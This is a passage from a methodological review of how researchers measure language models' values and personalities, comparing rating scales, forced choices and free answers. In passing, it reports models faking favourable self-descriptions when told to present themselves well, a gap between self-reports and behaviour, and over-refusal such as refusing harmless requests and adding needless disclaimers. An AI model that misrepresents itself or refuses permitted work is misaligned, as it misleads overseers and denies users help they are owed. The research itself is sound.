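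The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply word for word, and averaged the log-probabilities of the replies that expressed each value. This gave a second ranking of the ten values. The table shows the rank correlations, averaged over the eight models.

| Comparison | Log-probability of the whole reply | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| 40-item questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | −0.04 |
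| 21-item questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| 40-item and 21-item questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A *token* is a word or part of a word. Longer replies have a lower total probability because they contain more tokens, so a value expressed in long replies gets a low score in the middle column. Averaging per token removes most of this penalty. Song and colleagues prefer the whole-reply figures, but neither method is clearly right. Under both methods, the questionnaires agree much better with each other than with the replies, but the ratings have a weak relation to the replies under one method and none under the other.

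The questionnaire may not be the cause of the mismatch. If a model's values shaped which replies it favoured, replies that express the same value should have somewhat similar scores, but they were no more similar than replies grouped at random. The reply-based ranking may therefore mostly reflect something else, such as wording or length, in which case it can't match any good measure of values. Song and colleagues answer that the replies do contain information about values, since people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with. This makes the replies a reasonable test for people, but it doesn't show that the probability a model assigns to an exact wording measures its values.

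For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviour typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers, instead of using questions written for humans. Of these, 240 were direct statements, about half of them reversed, that a model rated from 1 to 5. The other 60 were scenarios with four possible answers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

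Models' scores on the direct statements were unrelated to their scores on the scenarios, with an average correlation of −0.067 for the same type of behaviour. Each type had only five scenarios, and scales that short are usually noisy, which lowers correlations. But a model that rates itself as cautious doesn't reliably choose the cautious option in a scenario.

Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing on five broad traits that he had derived from the direct statements. The models' self-ratings correlated with these human ratings at only 0.09 on average. The human ratings were noisy, but Contreras estimates that correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were still possible. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness, but with 25 models even this could be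 chance. These traits aren't values, but the results suggest that the problem is self-description itself, not only the use of questionnaires borrowed from psychology.

### What only ratings can show

Despite these faults, a rating probe is the only one of the three kinds that lets a model endorse every value or none. Qwen 2.5 7B gave universalism its highest rating, 2.67, which is between "not like me" and "a little like me". Qwen 3 30B gave power its lowest rating, 3.17. Rankings wouldn't show that the first model's highest rating was below the second model's lowest.

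This difference may come from response style. With ratings, a researcher can check by adding statements that deny the importance of each value and seeing whether Qwen 3 30B rejects them. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier check, which is to reverse the answer scale for half of the items without changing their wording. No one has yet tested this method, and it would only detect a preference for certain numbers or positions, not a habit of choosing the words "like me".

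If the model endorses all ten values and also rejects the statements that deny them, a tendency to agree with any statement doesn't explain its answers well. But a model trained to give approved answers would respond the same way, so the researcher would still need evidence from its behaviour.

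## What happens when models rate and choose between the same options

Ratings and forced choices distort measurements of a model's values in different ways, so researchers have begun to test the same models on the same material in both formats. When survey researchers compared the formats in people, the order of the values stayed much the same, but the correlations between the values changed. Studies of models have mainly tested whether the order stays the same.

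### Rating and choosing in 5,144 situations

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,144 situations from four existing collections. The largest, AIRiskDilemmas by Chiu and colleagues, supplies 3,000 dilemmas. DailyDilemmas adds 1,360 everyday decisions, MoralChoice adds 680 moral questions without an agreed answer, and ValuePortrait adds 104 longer social situations. Each ValuePortrait situation has five ready-made responses, and each situation in the other collections has two.

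The models completed three tasks for each situation. In the rating task, they rated one response at a time using one of six phrases, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In the choice task, they were given two responses and picked the one closer to what they would do or endorse, with every pair shown in both orders. In the free-answer task, they were given no responses and wrote briefly what should be done and why.

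The researchers tested 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. Twenty were chat models and 15 were base models, which haven't gone through instruction tuning.

Chetvergov and colleagues tested whether ratings predict choices by scoring each pair of responses 1 if the model chose the one it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. They averaged the scores within each collection, then averaged the four results so that each collection counted equally, and subtracted 0.5, the average expected from random choices. The final score can range from −0.5 to +0.5.

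The researchers could calculate this figure for 17 configurations, and it was positive for all 17 in all four collections. Ten of them, all chat models, also met every criterion the researchers had set in advance, including valid answers for at least 80% of each collection and a result that didn't depend on any one collection. Their median was +0.228, so a typical model in this group chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The median for all 17 was about +0.197.

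The results for the other seven configurations were also positive in every collection and statistically significant, so these configurations aren't counterexamples and must have failed because they gave too few valid answers. Ministral 8B, for example, gave a valid rating only 37% of the time. Missing answers could still make a model look more consistent than it is if it tends to give invalid answers when two responses are hard to compare.

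Tied ratings make the median of +0.228 harder to interpret. A model that never gave two responses the same rating would score +0.228 if it chose the lower-rated response 27% of the time. A model that gave tied ratings to 54% of the pairs could get the same score even if it always chose the higher-rated response when the ratings differed.

The order of the options also affected the choices. In all 18 configurations with enough data, the share of "A" answers differed significantly from 50%, with ten favouring A and eight favouring B. Ministral 8B had the largest bias, choosing A about 66% of the time. The median share was only 52% because biases in opposite directions nearly cancelled out across models. The same can happen within a model if it favours A in some situations and B in others, so a share near 50% doesn't rule out position bias.

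### From ready-made responses to free answers

In one ValuePortrait situation about a divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. In the choice task, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. When the model answered freely, it recommended seeing a lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources.

To compare the three tasks more generally, Chetvergov and colleagues used an automatic scorer to judge how far each text supports or opposes Schwartz's ten values. They built three value profiles for each model, from its ratings, its choices and its free answers. The median rank correlation between profiles was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers.

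With only ten values, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be clearly different from zero, so the last two figures are weak evidence about any single model. But the profiles from choices correlated positively with those from free answers in all 23 configurations that had both, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The correlation between ratings and choices varied much more, from −0.38 to 0.95.

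The higher median for ratings and choices partly reflects the design. Both profiles use the same ready-made responses, so they share the same value scores, including any scoring mistakes, whereas a free answer is new text that has to be scored separately. With only two responses, each profile is based on the difference between their value scores. The two profiles point the same way if the model chose the response it rated higher, and opposite ways if it didn't, so this part of the comparison mostly repeats the first test.

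The profiles also suggest that ties were common. A model called AVIBE had the lowest result of the ten on the first test, +0.174, yet its rating and choice profiles for the same situation had the fourth-best match of the 17. Frequent ties would explain this, because they pull the first measure towards zero but are left out of the second, since a tied pair has no rating profile to compare.

The table shows how seven of the ten values ranked on average. It includes results from a separate task in which the models answered the 40-item Portrait Value Questionnaire.

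| Value | Questionnaire | Ratings of responses | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The columns cover between 14 and 34 configurations, so small differences in rank mean little. Conformity, however, ranks ninth in the questionnaire and in the top three everywhere else. Within a model, the questionnaire and free-answer profiles had a median rank correlation of only 0.04. *GYROval* cites this figure to support using a single format. But the questionnaire also describes people in general terms instead of presenting situations, so the difference in content may explain some of the mismatch.

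The free-answer profiles are the least certain. The scorer found no value in almost half of the free answers, and no configuration met the 80% requirement for value profiles in all four collections. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore regard the question of a shared profile as unanswered. Universalism ranks ninth because the scorer found it in only 4.5% of free answers. When it did appear, the models nearly always supported it.

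In a final task, the models chose between their own free answer and each ready-made response, in both orders. A comparison scored +1 if the model chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the ready-made response both times, and 0 if the order changed its choice. All 17 configurations that met the criteria favoured their own answers, with a median score of 0.79. This pattern is strong, but it need not reflect the models' values, because a model may prefer its own answer for being more specific or closer to its usual style.

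All the models in the study have open weights, meaning anyone can download them, and most are fairly small. The results may not hold for the leading proprietary models.

### Why agreement doesn't settle the correlations

Forced choice can change the correlations between values even when a model's choices match its ratings perfectly. In this invented example, one model plays four personas. Each persona rates an honest response and a kind response from 1 to 6, then chooses between them.

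| Persona | Honest response | Kind response | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | Honest |
| B | 5 | 6 | Kind |
| C | 2 | 1 | Honest |
| D | 1 | 2 | Kind |

Every persona chooses the response it rated higher, so the result is +0.5, the maximum. Yet the ratings of the two responses correlate at +0.88, while their wins correlate at −1, so the two formats lead to opposite conclusions about whether honesty and kindness conflict.

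Chetvergov and colleagues' measure depends only on which of two ratings is higher. Their profile correlations also ignore a model's overall rating level, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the ten values. Both results therefore concern the model's priorities, which don't change when the total score is fixed. To test for artificial conflicts between values, a researcher would need to correlate the values with one another across many respondents, once using ratings and once using choices.

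### Personality tests and open conversations

Greater differences between models can also be misleading. In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, personality tests in rating and forced-choice formats. They report that the forced-choice test captured differences between the models better and that its scores depended less on the randomness setting.

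Neither result shows that forced choice is more accurate. Parents' average rankings were also more spread out than their ratings, partly because ranking forces people to make distinctions. The format may also partly explain the steadier scores. A slight change in how much a model agrees with a statement can move a rating by a point, but it changes a choice only if it reverses the order of two statements.

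Forced choice can reduce socially approved answers only if the options are similarly flattering. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the desirability of personality statements on a nine-point scale, then paired statements about different traits, matching desirability as closely as possible in each of the 30 pairs. For comparison, models also rated statements separately on a seven-point scale. But Chawota and colleagues found that, in people, such matching tends to make scores more ipsative, meaning that each score is relative to the respondent's other scores.

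*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) compared multiple choice with more natural conversation. Its program, ConflictScope, takes a list of values and generates situations in which two of them conflict. In the open-ended version, a language model writes a message from a user in that situation, and the researchers evaluate the tested model's reply. In these replies, models gave less support to protective values, such as harmlessness, and more to personal values, such as the user's autonomy, than they did in multiple choice.

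This may be one change rather than two, since protective values have to fall in a ranking if personal values rise past them. Still, the order changed, so a multiple-choice test could mislead a developer about how a model will treat users.

The researchers also put a detailed order of values in the model's instructions, which moved its behaviour 14% closer to that order. In *Mind the Gap*, by contrast, telling models to follow their own stated order rarely helped. The two studies used different values and situations, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

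### A negative correlation that survived the change of format

*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) came closer to testing for an artefact. Emotional labour is the effort of managing one's feelings to meet other people's expectations. The study distinguishes three strategies: surface acting, which means showing a different emotion while the original feeling persists; deep acting, which means changing the feeling before responding; and genuine expression, which means showing the feeling as it is.

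Models played 50 characters from film and television, each described by people's ratings on 40 pairs of adjectives, such as tense and relaxed. In each of 500 scenarios, the model chose one of three responses, each representing a different strategy. In one scenario, the character is being bullied at work while a newer colleague watches. The researchers then correlated the characters' personality traits with how often each character used each strategy.

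For GPT-5.4, more conscientious characters chose deep acting more often (+0.597) and genuine expression less often (−0.570). But the shares of each character's choices going to the three options add up to one, so the second result could be a by-product of the first.

To check this, Saim and Jiang repeated the test, this time having GPT-5.4 rate from 1 to 5 how likely the character was to adopt each strategy. The table shows the correlations with three of the five traits.

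| Trait | Format | Surface acting | Deep acting | Genuine expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Choice | −0.446 | +0.597 | −0.570 |
| Conscientiousness | Rating | −0.280 | +0.626 | −0.516 |
| Emotional stability | Choice | −0.350 | +0.522 | −0.517 |
| Emotional stability | Rating | −0.368 | +0.503 | −0.495 |
| Agreeableness | Choice | −0.276 | +0.144 | −0.072 |
| Agreeableness | Rating | +0.123 | +0.244 | +0.186 |

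The negative link between conscientiousness and genuine expression also appeared in the ratings, at −0.516. Ratings have no fixed total, so this is good evidence that the link isn't an artefact of forced choice. It also matters for the comparison with people, because earlier studies of workers found a positive link.

The wording of the question weakens the check somewhat. The character can respond in only one way, so the likelihoods of the three strategies should add up to one, and a model that takes the question literally would lower one rating when it raised another. Asking how appropriate each response was would have been safer. Agreeableness correlated positively with all three strategies, a pattern that scores with a fixed total could hardly produce, which suggests that the ratings weren't tied together this closely. With only 50 characters, though, none of these three correlations is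 clearly different from zero.

The check also leaves open whether the strategies conflict *with one another*. In the choice data, the correlations between the three shares depend entirely on how much each share varies, as for any three scores with a fixed total. The rating data could provide real evidence, but Saim and Jiang report only correlations between traits and strategies. Those correlations put limits on the missing one. If a trait correlates at $r_1$ with one strategy and at $r_2$ with another, the correlation between the two strategies must lie within

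$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

If a trait's correlation is +0.626 with deep acting and −0.516 with genuine expression, the correlation between the two strategies can be anywhere from about −0.99 to +0.34. So the strategies could be almost perfectly opposed, or characters who rate high on one could tend to rate somewhat higher on the other. A trait can push two strategies in opposite directions without the strategies being opposed overall, because other differences between characters may push them in the same direction.

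The researchers ran the rating check only on GPT-5.4 and with only one of their two ways of describing the characters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed a similar negative link between conscientiousness and genuine expression when it had to choose (−0.645), so the forced-choice pattern isn't specific to one model.

### Whether a ranking predicts other behaviour

If a ranking captures a model's priorities, it should predict choices that the researcher didn't use to build it. In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a researcher named Tim tested this with 43,960 questions from a data set by Zhang and colleagues. Each question lets a model express two of 3,302 values, and a grading model scores the answer on both. Tim treated each question as a contest between the two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model for each AI model, adjusting for questions worded to favour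 one value.

He then fitted the rankings on 90% of the contests and predicted the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 85.6% and GPT-4o only 63.9%. So a single ranking describes some models well and others poorly. Low accuracy may mean that a model's priorities depend on the question, or that it gives many values about equal weight, so contests between them are hard to predict.

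These contests also discard information in the original scores. In one question, a volunteer on a criminal case asks how the police can recover deleted files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical details and scored 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing". This counts only as a win for legal justice, just as scores of 6 and 4 would.

Tim also tested four models in longer conversations using Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one AI system questions another and a grader scores the transcript. Across 20 pairs of values, the value that ranked higher also tended to score higher in the conversations. The match was weaker for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because its scores for the values were closer together. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking score for "dramatic craft" was 1.73 points above its score for "narrative restraint", which implies that dramatic craft wins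 85% of the time. For Grok-4, the gap was 7.10 points, which implies that it wins almost every time.

The test was favourable to the rankings because Tim used only models whose choices they had predicted well, and pairs of values with large predicted gaps. The rankings were less reliable for comparing models. They predicted which model in a pair would lean further towards a value for only some pairs.

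The models' value rankings did not predict refusals. Tim wrote ten questions that models might or might not refuse, then reworded them to include values that a model ranked highly. Overall, this didn't make the models more willing to answer. But the rewording was sometimes a weak test of the ranking. For Grok-4, which ranks "academic excellence" highly, Tim added a remark about doing well in a calculus exam to a request for insulting claims about women drivers. The remark mentions the value but doesn't make it a reason to answer.

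A stricter test is whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. Researchers tried this with seven models and four writing tasks, including essays and translations. They told each model that winning a competition would bring about an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of three AI judges found no reliable improvement in any model's writing, on any task, when the outcome was from the top third. Telling the models to try harder did improve their writing, so they had room to do better.

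The models may not have believed that an essay could save lives, although naming harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt tended to make their writing worse. The result suggests that a forced-choice ranking isn't a good guide to what a model will make an effort for. The ranking could still predict what the model will choose, which was the question in most of the other tests.

### How noise can make two formats disagree

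When a model rates one option higher but chooses the other, it may seem to have different values in the two formats. Economists have drawn similar conclusions about people. In a classic experiment, people choose between a safer and a riskier bet, then say how much each is worth to them. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that this can happen even if everyone's preferences are stable. They assume that a person who prefers the safer bet will favour it more than half the time in both formats. The exact rates can differ, because one format may be noisier than the other. Suppose 60 people prefer the safer bet and 40 prefer the riskier one:

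| Group | Choose the safer bet | Price the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 60 who prefer the safer bet | 90% | 60% |
| 40 who prefer the riskier bet | 40% | 10% |
| All 100 | 70% | 40% |

In both formats, each group favours its preferred bet more than half the time. Yet of all 100 people, most choose the safer bet and most price the riskier one higher.

O'Donoghue and colleagues examined 323 earlier experiments and found that only 20% of the results clearly fell outside what stable preferences allow, even under their strictest assumptions. But when they used choices and valuations from the same people and made further assumptions about the noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 datasets, so noise doesn't explain everything. The differences went in both directions, so neither choosing nor valuing consistently made people look more cautious.

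For models, researchers can reduce the noise by repeating each question and averaging the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, giving six models descriptions of what a user wanted from a flight, flat or hotel room. One question asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. Another gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to like both offers equally.

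A model's separate valuations of two options should match its direct comparison of them. If the user would pay up to $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost $200, the second would need to be $50 cheaper to be equally appealing. The researchers found large differences between the two kinds of answer that random variation couldn't explain. The models were judging someone else's preferences, and neither question was a forced choice, so the result doesn't apply directly to tests of a model's own values.

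Chetvergov and colleagues collected one answer per question with the randomness setting at zero, so we can't tell from their data how much of the mismatch between ratings and choices is noise. Repeating the same prompt at that setting would add little. A better test would use several equivalent wordings and check whether the model favours the same response in most of them, both when it rates and when it chooses.

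In all of these comparisons, the format affects the results without making them arbitrary. A model's ratings predict many of its choices between the same responses, but match less closely what it writes when given no options. None of these studies examines how a model's values correlate with one another in each format, as Alwin and Krosnick did for parents. The evidence that forced choice can make compatible values look opposed therefore still comes from the mathematics and from surveys of people.

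## Recovering absolute levels from forced choices

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares argue that if a fixed total comes from counting wins, scoring the same choices differently might avoid it. When someone picks "I am careful over detail" over "I manage to relax easily", the traditional method gives conscientiousness a point, as if the person had agreed with the statement. But they may think neither statement describes them and the first is only slightly less wrong. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares replace the points with a statistical model of how people choose, and conclude that the problem of ipsative data "has been effectively solved".

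As proved earlier, choices contain only differences between *statements*, but the researcher wants scores for *traits*. These differences can contain information about a trait's level if several statements measure that trait to different degrees.

### From hidden utilities to choices

The method is called the Thurstonian item response model, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose theory of choice also underlies the utilities in *Utility Engineering*. It assumes that each statement has a hidden utility for each respondent, which in a personality test means how well the statement seems to describe them. For a statement $i$ that measures trait $a$, the utility is

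$$t_i = \mu_i + \lambda_i\,\eta_a + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the statement's average utility over all respondents, and $\eta_a$ is the respondent's level on the trait. The *loading* $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the utility depends on the trait. It is negative for a statement worded against the trait, such as "I miss important details" for conscientiousness. The last term is random noise with variance $\psi_i^2$.

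The respondent picks the statement with the higher utility. If statement $k$ measures a different trait $b$, and the noise is normally distributed, the probability of choosing $i$ is

$$\Pr(i \text{ over } k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_k + \lambda_i\eta_a - \lambda_k\eta_b}{\sqrt{\psi_i^2 + \psi_k^2}}\right).$$

As before, $\Phi$ is the normal curve that converts a gap in utility into a probability. Software estimates the loadings and the correlations between traits from all respondents' choices, then searches for the trait levels that best explain each respondent's answers.

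The statistical model sets the average of each trait to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so the "absolute" levels it estimates are relative to the other respondents. If every AI model in a study cared intensely about honesty, they could all still score close to 0. This doesn't affect correlations, which depend only on how respondents differ from one another.

### Two personas and three pairs of statements

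Suppose persona A has an honesty level of +1 and a kindness level of +0.5, while persona B has levels of −0.5 and −1. Both personas are half a point higher on honesty than on kindness, but A is higher than B on both traits. The table shows how often each persona would pick the honesty statement in three pairs, if all the statements are equally popular on average and each statement has a noise variance of $1 - \lambda^2$.

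| Pair | Loading of honesty statement | Loading of kindness statement | A picks honesty | B picks honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 92% | 8% |

For persona A and the second pair, the utility gap is 0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The noise has a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 0.84), or about 1.10, and $\Phi(0.6/1.10)$ is about 71%.

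In the first pair, the gap is 0.8 times the difference between honesty and kindness. Adding the same amount to both levels doesn't change the gap, so no number of pairs of this kind can distinguish the two personas. The second pair's gap depends on a different combination of the two levels, so a researcher who knows the loadings can use both pairs to solve for each level. For persona A, the difference is 0.5 and the second gap is 0.6, so its honesty must be +1 and its kindness +0.5. The kindness statement in the third pair might be "I rarely notice when people are upset". Its negative loading makes the gap depend on the *sum* of honesty and kindness, so the third pair separates the personas best.

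Equal loadings also hide the correlation between the traits. If honesty and kindness correlate at $\rho$, the traits contribute $2\lambda^2(1-\rho)$ to the variance of the utility gap. A correlation of 0 therefore produces exactly the same pattern of choices as a correlation of +0.5 with loadings 1.41 times as large and the same noise. *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* notes that a researcher whose statements have equal loadings within each pair may have to set one of the correlations between traits in advance. With only two traits, that is the correlation she wants to estimate.

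Unequal loadings don't fully solve the problem when there are only two traits and the statements come in pairs. The researcher then has to set one loading per trait to its true value, which she rarely knows. With more traits, each pair leaves some out, which usually provides enough information to estimate the loadings.

Recovering levels requires several statements per trait, clearly different loadings and more than two traits, and it works best if some statements are worded against the trait. Brown's example of a pair that fails completely is "My paperwork is always in order" and "I am always on top of my paperwork". People agree with both or neither depending on how conscientious they are, so everyone chooses more or less at random. She points out that no scoring model can fix this, because it is a property of comparisons themselves.

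### Tests on people and on simulated data

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tried the model on 610 people who had taken a test for sales and customer service staff. The test measures 16 traits with 128 statements in blocks of four. People rated each statement in a block from 1 to 5, then marked the one most like them and the one least like them, so the same people answered the same statements in both formats. A second sample of 219 call centre operators let them compare the scores with the bonuses the operators earned.

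| Answers and scoring | Average correlation between traits | Spread of people's overall levels | Average correlation with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, added up | +0.22 | 0.51 | +0.15 |
| Ratings, item response model | +0.21 | 0.47 | +0.15 |
| Choices, added up | −0.07 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Choices, item response model | +0.12 | 0.40 | +0.09 |

The third column is the standard deviation of each person's average over the 16 traits. With added-up choices it is almost zero because everyone has the same total, though not exactly zero because the researchers first put all the traits on the same scale. The item response model restored most of this spread and brought the average correlation about two thirds of the way back to that of the ratings.

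The model also removed some apparent conflicts. Adding up the choices gave main dimensions that set traits against each other, such as drive against agreeableness. The model gave four dimensions similar to those in the ratings, although empathy counted against dominance much more strongly in the choices (a loading of −0.55) than in the ratings (−0.16).

We can't tell from these data which format is closer to the truth. The model may have failed to recover part of the positive correlation, or response styles may have inflated the ratings. All 128 statements were also worded in favour of their traits, which Brown and Maydeu-Olivares acknowledge is not the best design for recovering levels.

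Simulations let researchers check estimates against the right answer, because they create the respondents. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, simulated tests with 5 to 30 traits and between 100 and 1,000 respondents, who ranked statements in blocks of three. When half of the statements were worded against their traits, the estimated correlations between traits were very accurate. When all the statements were worded in favour of their traits, the estimates were biased, most of all with five traits and by about 0.1 or less with ten or more.

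Adding up points biased the correlations between traits in a similar pattern to the item response model. Even when the statements had high loadings, the model recovered these correlations no better than simple addition. This undermines the claim that the scoring is at fault. The wording of the statements affected the correlations more than the scoring method did.

The item response model also produced trait scores closer to the true ones than adding up did. It recovered some of each respondent's overall level from statements worded in the same direction, which adding up cannot do. But even with high loadings and 30 correlated traits, the estimated and true overall levels correlated at no more than 0.85, so Schulte and colleagues call the scores partially ipsative.

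The figure of 0.1 may not apply to values, because the simulated traits were either uncorrelated or had the correlations found in a standard personality test, whereas people's ratings of values nearly all correlate positively. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares note that when traits correlate positively, levels are harder to recover from statements all worded in the same direction.

### Faking and the choice of blocks

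Statements worded in both directions help recover absolute levels, but they also make it easier to fake a good impression, as with the matched personality tests. A language model trained to give approved answers could pick the flattering statement as easily as a job applicant can.

The results can also depend on which statements appear together. Jansen and Schulze (2023), in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, reanalysed data from people who had compared 15 adjectives describing a conscientious person. They kept only the comparisons people would have made if the adjectives had been grouped in blocks of three, and tried three arbitrary groupings. The resulting scores correlated with those from the full set of comparisons at 0.91, 0.87 and −0.42, so the third grouping tended to reverse the order in which people ranked. This is an extreme case, because all the adjectives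 measured one trait in one direction, as in Brown's paperwork example.

### Nine language models told to make a good impression

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji applied the item response model to nine AI models, three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. They tested personality (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness) rather than values.

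The two items in each of the 30 pairs were closely matched for desirability, with an average gap of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.18 on the nine-point scale. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and another is "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself". AI models supplied the ratings, but their ratings of a separate list of 100 adjectives correlated with people's at 0.95.

The tested model answered with a number from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate), with 4 meaning "about the same". This shows how strongly the model favours one statement over the other, but two statements that both fit perfectly get the same answer as two that don't fit at all. The rating format used the same 60 statements.

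Each model played 50 personas with known target levels on the five traits. The researchers described these levels with adjectives and qualifiers such as "extremely" or "a bit". Each persona answered in each format twice, once under an instruction to be as honest as possible and once under an instruction to present itself "in the best possible light". The researchers measured distortion as the average shift in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that shift across personas.

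With ratings, all nine models shifted in the approved direction on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. The shifts were about as large as those of people told to fake their answers. With forced choice, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. Most models' overall distortion fell from above 0.5, a level the researchers advise avoiding, to a range they consider negligible to moderate.

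Okada and colleagues measured accuracy by correlating the estimated trait levels with the personas' targets under the honest instruction. With forced choice, most models reached a correlation of at least 0.50, which they consider acceptable, but ratings were often more accurate. The test somewhat favours ratings, because each persona gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. Okada and colleagues therefore recommend ratings when a model has no reason to present itself favourably, and matched forced choice when it does.

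The study doesn't report correlations between the traits in either format, so it can't show whether forced choice created false conflicts. It was well suited to checking this, because the researchers drew the personas' targets from known correlations, such as +0.43 between agreeableness and conscientiousness. Their scoring also started from the assumption that the five traits were unrelated, and it didn't estimate the correlations between them.

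A method can achieve high accuracy for each trait without recovering absolute levels. Suppose a method recovered the differences between a persona's traits perfectly but lost the persona's overall level, and count neuroticism in reverse, as emotional stability. The method's scores would still correlate with the targets at about 0.74, which the researchers would class as strong. But the correlations between traits would average about −0.25, compared with about +0.31 in the targets.

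The pairs in this test give little protection against that outcome. Recovery requires some pairs in which one statement is worded in favour of its trait and the other against. The test has 12 such pairs out of 30, but all 12 involve neuroticism, the one trait that people consider undesirable. If we count it as emotional stability, both statements in every pair point in the same direction. Matching statements for desirability almost guarantees this, because a statement in favour of one desirable trait and a statement against another rarely sound equally desirable. With only five traits, the design resembles the conditions in which Schulte and colleagues found the largest bias, although they simulated rankings rather than graded answers.

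Losing the overall level could also explain part of the fall in distortion. If a persona tries to look good by raising its scores on all five traits equally, the differences between them stay the same, and the faking doesn't appear in a purely relative score. Okada and colleagues checked accuracy and found that forced choice hadn't simply flattened the answers, but their accuracy results don't rule out that it removed much of the faking by removing the overall level.

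### Applying the model to AI values

The item response model assumes that the respondent forms a separate impression of each statement and then compares the two. There is some evidence that people do this. In a study cited by Schulte and colleagues, people who thought aloud while answering reported comparing the statements in pairs. AI models sometimes choose in other ways, as when their answers followed the option's letter rather than its content. Okada and colleagues randomised which statement appeared on the left so that a preference for one side would not consistently favour a trait, but such a preference still adds noise.

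The model also assumes that a statement's utility keeps rising or keeps falling as the trait increases. Brown's counterexample is "My attention to detail is about average", which best fits people in the middle. Many plausible statements about values are similar, such as "I tell small lies to spare people's feelings, but never large ones". Other scoring models can handle these statements, but the researcher has to decide which model suits each one.

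Okada and colleagues also estimated a single set of loadings for all nine AI models and both instructions. This puts all the scores on a common scale only if each statement reflects its trait equally well in every model. If "Am the life of the party" is a good sign of extraversion in GPT-5 but a poor one in Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimated loading will be wrong for both.

A more basic obstacle is that many studies of AI values use only one item per value. When Chiu and colleagues asked models directly whether privacy or truthfulness mattered more, each value was just a name. With a single item, researchers can't separate the level of the value from the appeal of the wording, and the choices reveal only differences. *Utility Engineering* has the same limitation because it fits one utility to each outcome. It also fits each AI model separately, so it has no differences between respondents from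 which to estimate loadings.

AIRiskDilemmas looks more promising because each value appears in many of its dilemmas. But one choice often affects several values, and a researcher would need to estimate how strongly each action reflects each value. That would take far more respondents than the 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. Even in Schulte and colleagues' simulations, where each statement measured only one trait, scores became less reliable in some conditions with only 100 respondents.

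To use the method properly, a researcher must write several statements for each value, including some that oppose it, and collect answers from many personas or models. Having the models rate the values she already has is much less work.

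## Comparing raw and normalised ratings to test for an artefact

Ratings show how highly a respondent rates the values overall, which forced choices don't. A researcher who collects both from the same respondents can check how much of an apparent conflict comes from the fixed total. If honesty and kindness correlate positively in the raw ratings but negatively after she subtracts each respondent's mean, the subtraction made the correlation negative. She has to look at the size of the correlation as well as its sign to see whether the two values still conflict in some weaker sense.

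### Running the comparison

1. Choose the respondents. If the conclusion is to be about one model, they should all come from that model, for example 200 personas that it plays.
2. Have every respondent rate each value separately and choose between every pair of values in both orders. With ten values and three statements per value, that is 30 ratings and 90 choices per persona, or 24,000 answers in all.
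3. Calculate the correlations between the values three times: from the raw ratings, from the ratings minus each respondent's mean, and from each value's share of the wins.
4. Compare the normalised ratings and the choices with the constant-sum baseline, which is −0.11 for ten values. Raw ratings have no fixed total, so their reference point is zero.
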